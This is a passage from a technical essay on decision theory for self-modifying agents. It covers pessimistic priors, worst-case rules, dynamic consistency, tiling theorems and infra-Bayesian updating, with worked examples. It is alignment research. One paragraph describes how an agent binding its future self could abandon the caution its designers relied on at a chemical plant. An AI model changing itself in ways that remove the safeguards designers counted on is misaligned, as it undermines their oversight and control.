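Now suppose the venture is a standoff over a contract that two companies want. The agent gains 1 if it holds firm and the rival backs down, loses 5 if both hold firm, and gets 0 if it backs down itself. It thinks the rival will hold firm with probability 0.4, so the numbers are the same as before and it backs down. The optimistic successor would hold firm. If the rival can inspect the successor and will yield to an opponent that is sure to hold firm, the pessimist expects to gain 1 by building it. If the pessimist isn't sure the rival will look, building the successor is still worthwhile when it thinks the probability of that is above about 0.58.

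A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes this motive in the game of Chicken, where a player may want to modify itself if its opponent will back down in response. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal test for a similar incentive to change goals. The test caps the value of a changed goal at the value of keeping the present one, and checks whether the cap alters the agent's choice. When the test is applied to priors, the cap makes no difference in the original venture, because changing the prior was worth less than keeping it. In the standoff, the cap removes the whole gain from changing the prior, which reveals the incentive.

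The pessimist might not need new beliefs, though. If the rival responds only to what the pessimist will do, the pessimist can keep its prior and commit to holding firm. It has to change the prior only if the rival responds to the prior itself, for example by yielding only to confident opponents.

### Learning by thinking

The optimistic successor gave harm a probability of 0.05 because an engineer had typed that number in. Suppose instead that a long calculation that nobody has run would show whether the venture is harmful. The agent would want a successor that runs the calculation and believes the result. It expects that successor to join in the 60% of cases where joining yields 1 and to abstain otherwise, for an expected value of 0.6. In the cases where it joins, this successor will be more optimistic than the one the agent refused.

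An agent could also revise its prior through thought alone, without a new observation. Standard Bayesian theory leaves out this kind of change because it treats the agent as already knowing everything that follows from its beliefs. Radical probabilism, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's alternative, allows it, even when the agent can't foresee how its beliefs will change. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* explains that the agent still can't expect its beliefs to move in a known direction. It may trust the outcome of its own reasoning, but it has no reason to take a pill that changes its beliefs arbitrarily.

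The basic argument therefore also requires that the successor's prior contain no information the agent lacks. If the engineer had chosen 0.05 after years of studying such ventures, the choice would be evidence, and facts about where the agent's own prior came from might be evidence too. Demski also points out that an agent can notice a consistent error without a world-model that explains it. If it had given harm a probability of 0.4 in a hundred similar ventures and only ten had proved harmful, it could lower its next estimate.

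Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, models an agent that is unsure which of several priors to trust and uses the one it trusts most. Becoming aware of a possibility it had never considered can change which prior that is, so an agent with even slight doubts about a pessimistic prior might drop it.

### The tiling theorems

A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays in the counterfactual mugging.

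UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, chooses a whole policy at once. In a fair environment, where rewards depend only on behaviour, a policy that includes self-modification is worth the same as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't work out every future decision in one computation.

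UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, so its responses can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, with no memory of the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-third chance that its other press is green, it presses red. This agent is pessimistic about itself and would gain from being modified to press green both times.

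To exclude such cases, the main theorem for UDT 1.0 makes five assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force further modifications.
- Modifying a future response is worth the same as pretending to do so and then responding that way anyway.
- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will choose.
- The best response to the other observation, considered alone, is also part of the best pair of responses.
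- Trusting the later choice to come from the best pair is worth at least as much as knowing which pair that is.

Forcing a later response is then worth no more than the best pair of choices, and the agent expects to get that much by leaving its later self alone. It therefore doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, although it may be indifferent. The theorem applies however pessimistic or optimistic the prior is.

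Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes it. If the agent misjudges that value by up to $\epsilon$, a self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most $\epsilon$. For a suitable learning agent, under further conditions, the average apparent advantage of modifying itself tends to zero. But the average can tend to zero even if large errors keep occurring at ever longer intervals, and a single large error can lead the agent to make a change it can't undo.

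## Why would a worst-case agent want to bind its future self?

A worst-case agent may want to bind its future self because it may plan one response to an observation and then prefer another once it sees that observation. The world-model that is worst for its whole policy may not be the one that is worst for that particular response, so the policy's worst-case value doesn't generally split into one term for each observation. The value of an expected-utility agent's policy does split this way, so that agent usually has no need to bind its later self.

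### Heads or tails

A guessing game from work on infra-Bayesianism illustrates the problem. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, then says "heads" or "tails". It has two world-models. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 for naming the other. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads" if the coin lands heads, but 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails.

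| Plan | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Before the toss, the worst-case agent plans to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin then lands heads and the agent conditions each model on that result. Saying "tails" is now worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS. Each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. If it says "heads", it follows the plan of matching the coin, which guaranteed only half as much as always saying "tails".

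A small change to the payoffs makes the agent reverse its preference instead of becoming indifferent. Suppose that in REVERSE HEADS, saying "heads" after heads earns 0.1 instead of 0. The best advance plan is still to say "tails" every time, which guarantees 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.3. But once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" earns 0.1 in the worst case and saying "tails" earns 0, so the agent abandons its plan.

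The conflict remains in the original game if the agent can choose at random. It should always say "tails" after tails. If it says "tails" after heads with probability $q$, its plan is worth

$$1-\frac{q}{2}\ \text{ in COPY}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac14+\frac{q}{2}\ \text{ in REVERSE HEADS.}$$

The two values are equal when $q$ is 0.75, which guarantees 0.625. Once the coin lands heads, though, the agent compares $1-q$ with $q$ and sets $q$ to 0.5. Evaluated before the toss, that choice is worth 0.75 in COPY but only 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.125 beforehand to force its later self to set $q$ to 0.75.

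The plan favours "tails" after heads because REVERSE HEADS is the model in which the agent most needs to earn more. If the coin lands tails, the agent can earn 1 in COPY but only 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Once the coin lands heads, conditioning removes the tails branch from the calculation. The two models then look symmetric, so the agent has no reason to favour either.

### When does the worst case get chosen?

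Whether the later self is making a mistake depends on when Grünwald and Halpern's imaginary bookie chooses between COPY and REVERSE HEADS. If the bookie has to choose before the toss, the plan with $q = 0.75$ guarantees 0.625. If the bookie can wait for the toss, then after tails it will choose REVERSE HEADS, and after heads it will choose whichever model is worse for the agent. Against that bookie the same plan guarantees only 0.375, while $q = 0.5$ guarantees 0.5. Binding the later self to 0.75 would then lower the agent's guarantee by 0.125 instead of raising it by that amount.

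Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the agent is not really inconsistent as long as it keeps to one game. The advance plan is right both before and after the observation if the bookie is early, and the conditioned choice is right at both times if the bookie is late. The inconsistency arises when the agent plans against the early bookie and then acts as if it faced the late one.

For an agent with no opponent, the question is whether the toss could affect which model is true. If the game is either COPY or REVERSE HEADS regardless of how the coin lands, the early bookie is the better comparison. The later self can reasonably defer to the plan, even though its earlier self had less information when making it. The plan already specified what to do after heads, and heads was equally likely in both models, so the toss gave no evidence about which of them is true.

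In Grünwald and Halpern's basic example, an agent predicts a hidden digit, 0 or 1. It knows that the digit is 1 with probability 2/3, and it will see a signal first, but it has no idea how the signal relates to the digit. Its best advance plan is to ignore the signal and predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. But after either signal, conditioning allows the probability that the digit is 1 to be anything from 0 to 1. This is called dilation, and the worst-case response is to choose a prediction by tossing a fair coin, which is wrong half the time. The agent knows all this before it sees the signal, so it would pay up to a sixth of the cost of an error to hold itself to its plan. It might also pay not to see the signal.

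Conditioning can also discard evidence about which distribution is true. Grünwald and Halpern describe a case with two possible distributions, illustrated here with particular numbers. Under the first, the signal is 0 with probability 0.9, and the digit is 1 with probability 0.9 after a signal of 0 and 0.1 after a signal of 1. Under the second, the signal is 0 with probability 0.1, and the digit is 1 with probability 0.1 after a signal of 0 and 0.9 after a signal of 1. The digit is therefore 1 with probability 0.82 overall under either distribution, so always predicting 1 is right 82% of the time.

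Now suppose the signal is 0. This signal is nine times as probable under the distribution that makes the digit likely to be 1, so it is strong evidence for that distribution if the bookie chose early. But conditioning rescales each distribution separately, which discards the comparison. The later agent knows only that the probability of a 1 could be 0.9 or 0.1, so it tosses a coin and is right half the time. An update rule could remove the conflict if it kept track of both how well each model had predicted the observation and what the agent would have earned otherwise.

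The same problem arises in the Monty Hall game, whose starting assumptions few people would call gloomy. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks one, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when both other doors hide goats. Switching wins the car two times in three however the host chooses, so it is the best worst-case plan, even if it carries a small penalty.

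Once the host has opened a door, the probability that the car is behind the contestant's original door could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on the host's habit. With the penalty included, Grünwald and Halpern calculate that a contestant who conditions and then applies the worst-case rule will switch slightly less than half the time. That lowers the overall chance of winning from two thirds to about a half.

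### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews several ways an agent can respond when its preferences will change like this, using an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A person would most like to try an addictive drug and then stop. Their second choice is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. But once they have started, they will prefer to continue.

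A *naive* agent ignores the coming change, starts taking the drug intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* agent predicts that it won't stop, so it never starts. A *resolute* agent starts and then stops, because that was the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in 1990 for agents that depart from expected utility.

In the guessing game, the three agents differ as follows:

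| Agent | Guarantee it expects | Guarantee it gets | Most it would pay for binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Resolute | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |

Suppose someone offers each of them a certain 0.55 instead of the game. The naive agent turns it down because it expects a guarantee of 0.625, but it ends up with a guarantee of only 0.5. The sophisticated agent accepts the 0.55 unless it can buy a binding mechanism for less than 0.075. The resolute agent turns the offer down and carries out its plan.

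Lotito gives a similar case that doesn't involve the worst-case rule. An agent wants a 33% chance of $2,500, but to get it, the agent must later turn down a certain $2,400. A sophisticated agent knows that it would take the $2,400 when the time came, so at the start it settles for a 34% chance of $2,401, with $1 otherwise, even though it prefers the gamble that a resolute agent gets.

In McClennen's analysis, as Lotito explains it, the naive agent gives up dynamic consistency. The sophisticated agent gives up valuing a plan the same whether it can carry out the whole plan with a single choice at the start or has to choose again at each step. A binding mechanism is worth the difference between those two values to it. The resolute agent gives up *separability*, the condition that an agent should choose at each point as if it were facing the remaining options for the first time. An agent that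 first met the guessing game after the coin had landed heads would set $q$ to 0.5, but the resolute agent, with the same options, sets it to 0.75.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended giving up separability for agents that don't maximize expected utility, even though this might look like letting something that didn't happen influence a choice. He argued that a risk the agent has already run still matters to its preferences, because the agent has borne that risk even if it came to nothing. In the guessing game, the resolute agent still considers what it would have earned after tails. It says "tails" after heads to balance those earnings, and that reason still holds after the toss.

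Resoluteness also affects whether an agent needs to modify itself. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* suggests that if a rational agent can simply make a resolution and keep it, spending resources to penalize or remove its future options may be needlessly roundabout. People often break resolutions, but designers could make an artificial agent resolute from the start. A worst-case agent that chose a whole policy at once, as UDT 1.1 does, would have nothing to gain from binding itself.

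People seem to vary in how they handle the conflict. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* uses data from an economic experiment to classify participants who depart from expected utility as resolute, naive or sophisticated. It also rejects the hypothesis of Bayesian updating for more than half of all participants. An artificial agent could follow the worst-case rule in any of the same three ways, so we can't predict from the rule alone whether it will want to rewrite itself.

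### What the binding preserves

Pessimism therefore gives a sophisticated worst-case agent a reason to modify itself. The agent compares successors by their worst case over COPY and REVERSE HEADS, and the best is the one that, after heads, says "tails" three times in four. It wants to preserve its original worst-case plan by stopping its later self from calculating a new worst case after the toss. It doesn't want to drop REVERSE HEADS from its set or start averaging over the models.

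Such an agent isn't reflectively consistent in how it updates, because it would reject a successor that conditions and replans as it does. This doesn't show that its worst-case standard is unstable.

Preserving the plan can make an agent's behaviour more or less cautious. *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2022) gives an example about climate sensitivity, the warming that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Experts agree that the probability of low sensitivity is 1/3. Their estimates for medium sensitivity range from 1/6 to 1/2, and high sensitivity has the remaining probability. One policy succeeds if sensitivity is low or high, and another succeeds if it is medium or high.

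A government using the worst-case rule prefers the medium-or-high policy, which succeeds with probability 2/3 according to every expert. The low-or-high policy might succeed with probability only 1/2. Now suppose the government will learn whether sensitivity is high before it acts. If it is high, both policies succeed. If it isn't, the worst-case probability of success is 2/5 for the low-or-high policy and 1/3 for the medium-or-high policy, so the government switches to low-or-high. Bastianello and colleagues point out that a decision-maker of this kind can know in advance that it will regret its first choice. Binding itself would hold the government to the policy with the known odds, which is more cautious by its original standard.

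At the chemical plant, binding could have the opposite effect. Suppose the sound model also predicts that the old equipment is wearing out, so that running as usual is worth 0.5 under the sound model and 0.6 under the faulty one. The laboratory report is right nine times in ten, and the agent can't randomize. Running as usual regardless of the report guarantees 0.5. Switching to the new process only after a clean report is worth 0.86 under the sound model and 0.54 under the faulty one. Its worst case is better, so the agent plans to switch if the report is clean.

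When a clean report arrives, the worst case for the new process is a wrecked plant, worth 0, and the worst case for running as usual is worth 0.5, so the agent refuses to switch. Before the report, the faulty model counted less against the plan, because under that model a clean report was unlikely and the agent would probably have kept running the plant as usual. Once the agent conditions on the clean report, it no longer takes either fact into account.

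A sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.04 to make its later self switch. Without this binding, it would never try the new process. Binding makes it try the process after every clean report, which gives it a one-in-ten chance of wrecking the plant if the faulty model is true. Designers who counted on the agent to keep refusing would lose that protection, even though the agent had followed its worst-case plan exactly.

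## Can a worst-case rule be made consistent over time?

A worst-case agent would have no reason to bind its later self if that self already wanted to carry out the plan. Three methods are known to achieve this. The first adds world-models to the agent's set, which changes the plan to match what the later self would choose. The other two make the later self choose what was originally planned, either by conditioning only some of the models or by recording what the agent would have earned in other branches. The guessing game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS illustrates the drawback of each method.

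### Adding world-models until the conflict disappears

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, worked out which sets of distributions keep a worst-case agent consistent when it conditions each member separately. They call such a set *rectangular*. If the observation is either heads or tails, a set $P$ is rectangular when it contains every distribution of the form

$$m(H)\,p(\cdot\mid H)+m(T)\,p'(\cdot\mid T)$$

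where $m$, $p$ and $p'$ are any members of $P$. The agent must therefore allow for a world that has one member's probability of heads, another member's probabilities for what follows heads, and a third member's for what follows tails. With more observations, the same condition applies at every step.

Their theorem covers agents that use the worst-case rule after every history and care only about what can still happen. Under some technical conditions, such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each member by Bayes' rule.

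The set containing COPY and REVERSE HEADS isn't rectangular, because it has no game that pays like COPY after heads and like REVERSE HEADS after tails. The smallest rectangular set that contains both games adds that one and the game that pays like REVERSE HEADS after heads and like COPY after tails. It also adds mixtures, but these never change the worst case. As before, the agent always says "tails" after tails, and $q$ is its probability of saying "tails" after heads.

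| Game | Value if $q = 0.75$ | Value if $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| COPY after heads, REVERSE HEADS after tails | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS after heads, COPY after tails | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The old plan of 0.75 now guarantees only 0.375. The best plan is $q = 0.5$, which is also what the agent will choose once it has seen heads. Its worst-case value now splits into one term for each observation, as an expected-utility agent's value does:

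$$\tfrac12\times(\text{worst case after heads})+\tfrac12\times(\text{worst case after tails})=\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.5$$

The agent is now consistent, but only because it is more pessimistic, and its guarantee has fallen from 0.625 to 0.5. The lower figure is right if the agent faces the late bookie, who can choose the game after seeing the toss. But if the toss can't affect which game it is, the agent is guarding against two games that cannot occur. In the original two games its behaviour guarantees 0.5, the same as the sophisticated agent got without any repair, so the enlargement removes the agent's wish to bind itself without recovering any of the loss.

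The enlargement can also conflict with known facts. Epstein and Schneider illustrate this with an urn that has the same odds as the climate example. In the climate example, one distribution in the enlarged set gives low sensitivity a probability of 5/9, although every expert puts it at 1/3. This lowers the worst case for the medium-or-high policy from 2/3 to 4/9. The low-or-high policy still guarantees 1/2, so the government prefers it from the start.

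Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in a case like this, but they distinguish the probability laws an agent thinks possible from the set that represents its preferences. The second set already includes the agent's reasoning about its own later choices, so the 5/9 needn't be a belief. This means the government isn't believing something false, though it still turns down a known 2/3 chance of success.

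Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the government were going to learn first whether sensitivity was low, the original set would already be rectangular and the enlarged one would not. A designer using this repair therefore has to know in advance what the agent will observe and when.

In other settings, the set of models is rectangular from the start. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a quantity moves up or down by one at each step, and the agent knows only that the probability of an upward move lies in some interval. If the probability can be anywhere in the interval at every step, whatever happened before, the set is rectangular and needs no extra models.

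At the chemical plant, enlarging the set would make the laboratory report useless to the agent. The enlarged set contains a model in which a clean report has a probability of 0.9, as in the sound model, but the process then wrecks the plant, as in the faulty one. Switching after a clean report now guarantees only 0.05, so the agent plans to run the plant as usual whatever the laboratory finds. This might please a designer who wanted the agent to keep refusing, but the agent is consistent only because it ignores a report that is right nine times in ten.

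### Conditioning only some of the models

Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) leaves the original set of priors unchanged when the agent makes its plan. After the observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of the priors and drops the rest. Which ones it keeps depends on its plan and the options it had. Under the priors it keeps, the planned response must be at least as good as any alternative that would have left the plan's other branches unchanged.

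In the guessing game, suppose the set contains every mixture of the two games, and let $w$ be the weight a mixture gives to REVERSE HEADS. The toss is no evidence about the game, so seeing heads doesn't change $w$. Saying "tails" with probability $q$ is then worth

$$(1-w)(1-q)+wq$$

If the agent keeps every $w$ from 0 to 1, it sets $q$ to 0.5 and breaks its plan. If it instead drops all the mixtures with $w$ below 0.5, the worst remaining mixture for any $q$ from 0.5 to 1 is $w = 0.5$, under which every answer is worth 0.5. Any $q$ below 0.5 has a lower worst case. The planned 0.75 therefore ties for the best worst case, and the agent can carry out its plan if it breaks the tie in the plan's favour.

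The mixtures the agent keeps depend on what would have happened after tails. Suppose the two games swap their payoffs in that branch, so that COPY pays 0.5 whatever the agent says and REVERSE HEADS pays 1 for "tails". The payoffs after heads are the same as before, but the best plan is now to say "tails" after heads only one time in four. To follow that plan, the agent must drop the mixtures with $w$ above one half instead.

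Hanany and Klibanoff show that one fixed set of updated beliefs won't always work, even though keeping only the even mixture would work in both versions above. Their example uses an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other eighty are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent thinks the probability of drawing red is between 1/4 and 5/12. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red for a prize of 1. A yellow ball pays nothing in one version of the game and 1 in the other.

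When yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on black, which has a known chance of 1/3. When yellow pays 1, it plans to bet on red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of 2/3. After the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and conditions every member of its set of probabilities, the probability of black ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. It then prefers black in both versions, so when yellow pays 1 it breaks its plan to bet on red.

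Adding a third option that pays 19/36 whether the ball is black or red doesn't change the best plans. But to prefer black to the new option, the agent can keep only probabilities of black that are at least 19/36, and to prefer red to it, only those that are at most 17/36. No probability meets both conditions, so the agent has to hold different beliefs about the same ball, after the same news, depending on what a yellow ball would have paid.

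### Recording what the agent would have earned

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to set out in 2020, keeps every model but attaches two numbers to it. The *scale* starts at 1 and shrinks according to how probable the model made the observation. The *offset* starts at 0 and collects the utility the agent expected, under that model, in the branches that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

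$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is the scale and $b$ is the offset. $L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and $g$ is the utility of a history. $\mu L$ is $\mu$ restricted to the histories that fit the observation, and $\mu((1-L)g)$ is the expected utility from the histories that don't.

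Suppose the coin lands heads. Both games gave heads a probability of 0.5, so each has a scale of 0.5. After tails, the agent would have said "tails" and earned 1 in COPY or 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Since tails also had a probability of 0.5, the offsets are 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" with probability $q$ is now worth

$$0.5(1-q)+0.5\ \text{ in COPY}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5q+0.25\ \text{ in REVERSE HEADS.}$$

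These are the same values as before the toss, so the best choice is still $q = 0.75$ and the agent wants to do what it planned. REVERSE HEADS has the smaller offset, so the agent says "tails" more often to make up for it.

Aryal and colleagues then rescale the result so that a constant reward of 0 has a value of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. In the guessing game, COPY and REVERSE HEADS both get a scale of 1, with an offset of 0.5 for COPY and none for REVERSE HEADS. The agent compares $1.5-q$ with $q$ and again chooses 0.75. If the set has only one member, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

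An ordinary set of probabilities has no offset. According to Wang (2003), Gilboa and Schmeidler examined updates that assign a payoff to the event that didn't happen, for agents that handle ambiguity in a related way called Choquet expected utility. For the agent's updated preferences to keep the same form, the update must assume that this event would have brought either the best or the worst possible payoff. Infra-Bayesianism can use the payoff the agent actually expected in that event because its updated models include offsets.

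The scale keeps the evidence that plain conditioning discards. At the plant, a clean report leaves the sound model with a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.05, and the faulty model with a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 0.54. With these numbers included, each option has the same value as before the report, so the agent switches as planned.

### The price of remembering other branches

Both the infra-Bayesian update and Hanany and Klibanoff's rules make an agent's choices depend on branches that can no longer happen. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent had committed itself to the poor plan of saying "heads" after tails. If the coin lands heads, the commitment never takes effect, but it still gives COPY an offset of 0 instead of 0.5. This changes the agent's best response from saying "tails" three times in four to saying it one time in four. Two agents with the same models and payoffs could therefore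 act differently because of what each would have done after tails.

Epstein and Schneider exclude this by assumption, since their agents care only about what can still happen. McClennen's resolute agent gives up this assumption, known as separability, and Machina's defence of giving it up applies here too. The dependence also creates a practical difficulty, because offsets are amounts of utility, so the agent can't update its beliefs without knowing its goals. If designers changed its utility function after the toss, its offsets would still measure the tails branch by the old goals.

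On a rectangular set, the other branches no longer affect the agent's choice. If the agent applies the infra-Bayesian update to the four games in the table, the worst case after heads always includes the same 0.25 from the tails branch, so the agent sets $q$ to 0.5, as it would by conditioning. Whether the later self should consider the tails branch therefore depends partly on which games are possible.

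### Does the earlier self have any authority?

When Kosoy and Appel presented their update online, one reader asked why an agent's original plan should override its judgment after seeing heads. In the version of the game with the 0.1 payoff, "heads" has the better worst case once the coin has landed heads, which seemed to the reader like a reason to reject the plan.

Kosoy replied that one could also ask why a Bayesian's beliefs today should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule, if priors are subjective. She supposed that the earlier self could make its descendants act optimally from its own point of view. An expected-utility maximizer in that position would give its descendants Bayes' rule, and a worst-case agent would give them the infra-Bayesian update. She added that learning guarantees are also measured from the starting point, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent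 with that starting point.

This reply doesn't show that the earlier self is wiser, but it still applies to self-modification, because an agent deciding what successor to build is the earlier self and will judge the successor by its own standard. The timing of self-modification therefore matters. Suppose an agent has been conditioning each model separately and gains the ability to rewrite itself only after the coin has landed heads. It then has no motive to restore the 0.75 plan, because 0.5 is better by its current standard, and it would preserve that standard in its successor.

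Kosoy also allowed that an earlier self may have reason to trust later reasoning more than its own, for instance if the later self has run computations that the earlier one could not. In that case, she wrote, the agent needs some kind of radical probabilism, which Demski describes for ordinary beliefs.

Another participant doubted that dynamic consistency matters much for a limited agent that keeps replacing its basic concepts. The usual argument for consistency is that somebody could exploit an inconsistent agent by leading it back to roughly where it started, only poorer. But an agent that has permanently changed how it models the world may never return there. On this view, it might be enough for the agent to limit its losses from inconsistency. Kosoy saw no need for a weaker requirement when the theory already meets the stronger one, but she expected practical algorithms to use simpler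 updates.

### What consistency proves about self-modification

Suppose an agent with a set $M$ updates consistently and, if left alone, will follow the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest worst-case value. Any successor will also follow some policy $\pi$, and

$$\min_{\nu\in M}E_\nu^{\pi}[U]\ \le\ \min_{\nu\in M}E_\nu^{\pi^*}[U]$$

So no successor can look strictly better to the agent than making no change. The same argument protects a pessimistic prior, except that here the agent uses a worst case instead of an average. The assumptions are also the same, except that the agent judges its successor by its present set instead of its present prior. For an agent with a rectangular set, $M$ is the enlarged set, so the agent avoids self-modification only when it judges successors by this more pessimistic standard.

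The result rules out a strict gain from self-modification, but the agent could still make changes that leave it no worse off. In the guessing game, one of the updates that Hanany and Klibanoff's approach allows keeps only the even mixture of COPY and REVERSE HEADS. With only one model left, the agent could carry out its plan perfectly, but it would no longer be a worst-case reasoner. Dynamic consistency therefore may not keep the agent pessimistic, even though it preserves the plan.

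The inequality also takes the set of models as given. Suppose the actual game pays 1 for naming the side that didn't come up, whichever way the coin lands. The 0.75 plan would then earn 0.375, although the agent had calculated a guarantee of 0.625. A consistent agent would have kept to the plan anyway. None of the three repairs specifies what to do with a model the agent thinks of only after the toss.

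*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) lists self-modifying agents among the cases where an agent may be unable to model the true environment. Infra-Bayesians address this by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might specify every second digit of a sequence and allow any digits in between. The agent then needs a true partial description instead of a complete one, but a partial description can still be false.

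The theory has changed form since 2020. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a newer introduction that Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own, starts with closed, convex sets of distributions and introduces more general objects later. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of distributions over outcomes. Nature can pick a different member of the set each round, in response to the whole history. Such a hypothesis is rectangular across rounds because it constrains each round separately and allows any combination across rounds.

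Appel and Kosoy define an agent's *regret* as the gap between the reward it gets and the worst-case value it could have secured if it had known the true hypothesis. They prove that in a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, played for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, an agent can keep its total regret from growing faster than $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its average regret per episode therefore tends to zero. The agent picks a whole policy for each episode, so the conflict between planning and updating doesn't arise within an episode.

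Computation is a harder problem. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could also have regret that grows only with the square root of $T$. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies computation in simpler problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with imprecise odds. The agent has to learn the set as it goes, but it only has to match the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is easier than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight.

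Aryal and colleagues have built the first working agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update. Each update transforms the corners of the agent's set without creating new ones, so the program can store only the corners. The agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which the state never changes. A later choice can depart from an earlier plan only in decisions with several steps, which they leave to future work.

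A larger agent would probably have to forget some of what the exact update records. Kosoy has conjectured that, in environments where the agent can always get back to any state, an update that forgets everything except the current state might lose only about $1-\gamma$ in expected utility, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. If this is right, an agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.99 would lose roughly 0.01, and it would gain from binding its later self only if doing so lost less utility than that.

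## Would a pessimistic agent gather the information that ends its caution?

A dynamically consistent agent follows its plan, but the plan can include finding out whether an action it fears is dangerous. If what it learns is reassuring, the agent stops being cautious about that action without any change to its design. Whether a pessimistic agent seeks this information depends on its current beliefs and decision rule, and an agent with a gloomy prior can decide differently from one that uses the worst-case rule.

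### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can choose an action now, or learn the answer to some question at no cost and then choose. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximizer never expects to do worse by learning first. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof. Let $p(o)$ be the probability of answer $o$, and let $EU(a\mid o)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ given that answer. An agent that chooses now has to take the same action whatever the answer is, while an agent that learns first can pick the best action for each answer:

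$$\max_a \sum_o p(o)\,EU(a\mid o)\ \le\ \sum_o p(o)\,\max_a EU(a\mid o)$$

The inequality holds because, for every answer, the best action given that answer is at least as good as the one the agent would have chosen without it. The right side is larger only if some possible answer would change the agent's choice.

At the chemical plant, the agent that assigns the faulty model a probability of 0.5 gets 0.6 by running as usual. If it can wait for the laboratory report and switch when the report is clean, it expects 0.705. It would therefore give up as much as 0.105 to see the report, which might end its caution.

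A more pessimistic agent may not give up anything for a report. If it gives the faulty model a probability of 0.9, no single report would change its decision to run the plant as usual, so one report is worth nothing to it. Two independent reports are worth about 0.019, because it would switch if both were clean. An agent that considered only one report at a time would never request the first.

The theorem also assumes that learning the answer doesn't change what the actions are worth, which fails for someone who reads the plot summary of a crime novel before deciding whether to read the book. It assumes too that the act of looking isn't evidence about the payoffs, which fails in one of Schwarz's examples. A reliable predictor fills two boxes before the agent decides whether to look out of the window. If she predicted that it would look, she put $1 in the black box, and otherwise she put $2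 in the white one. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, from which it expects $1. If it looks, it will conclude that she predicted this and take the black box, from which it expects only 50 cents before looking. A causal decision theorist would therefore rather not look.

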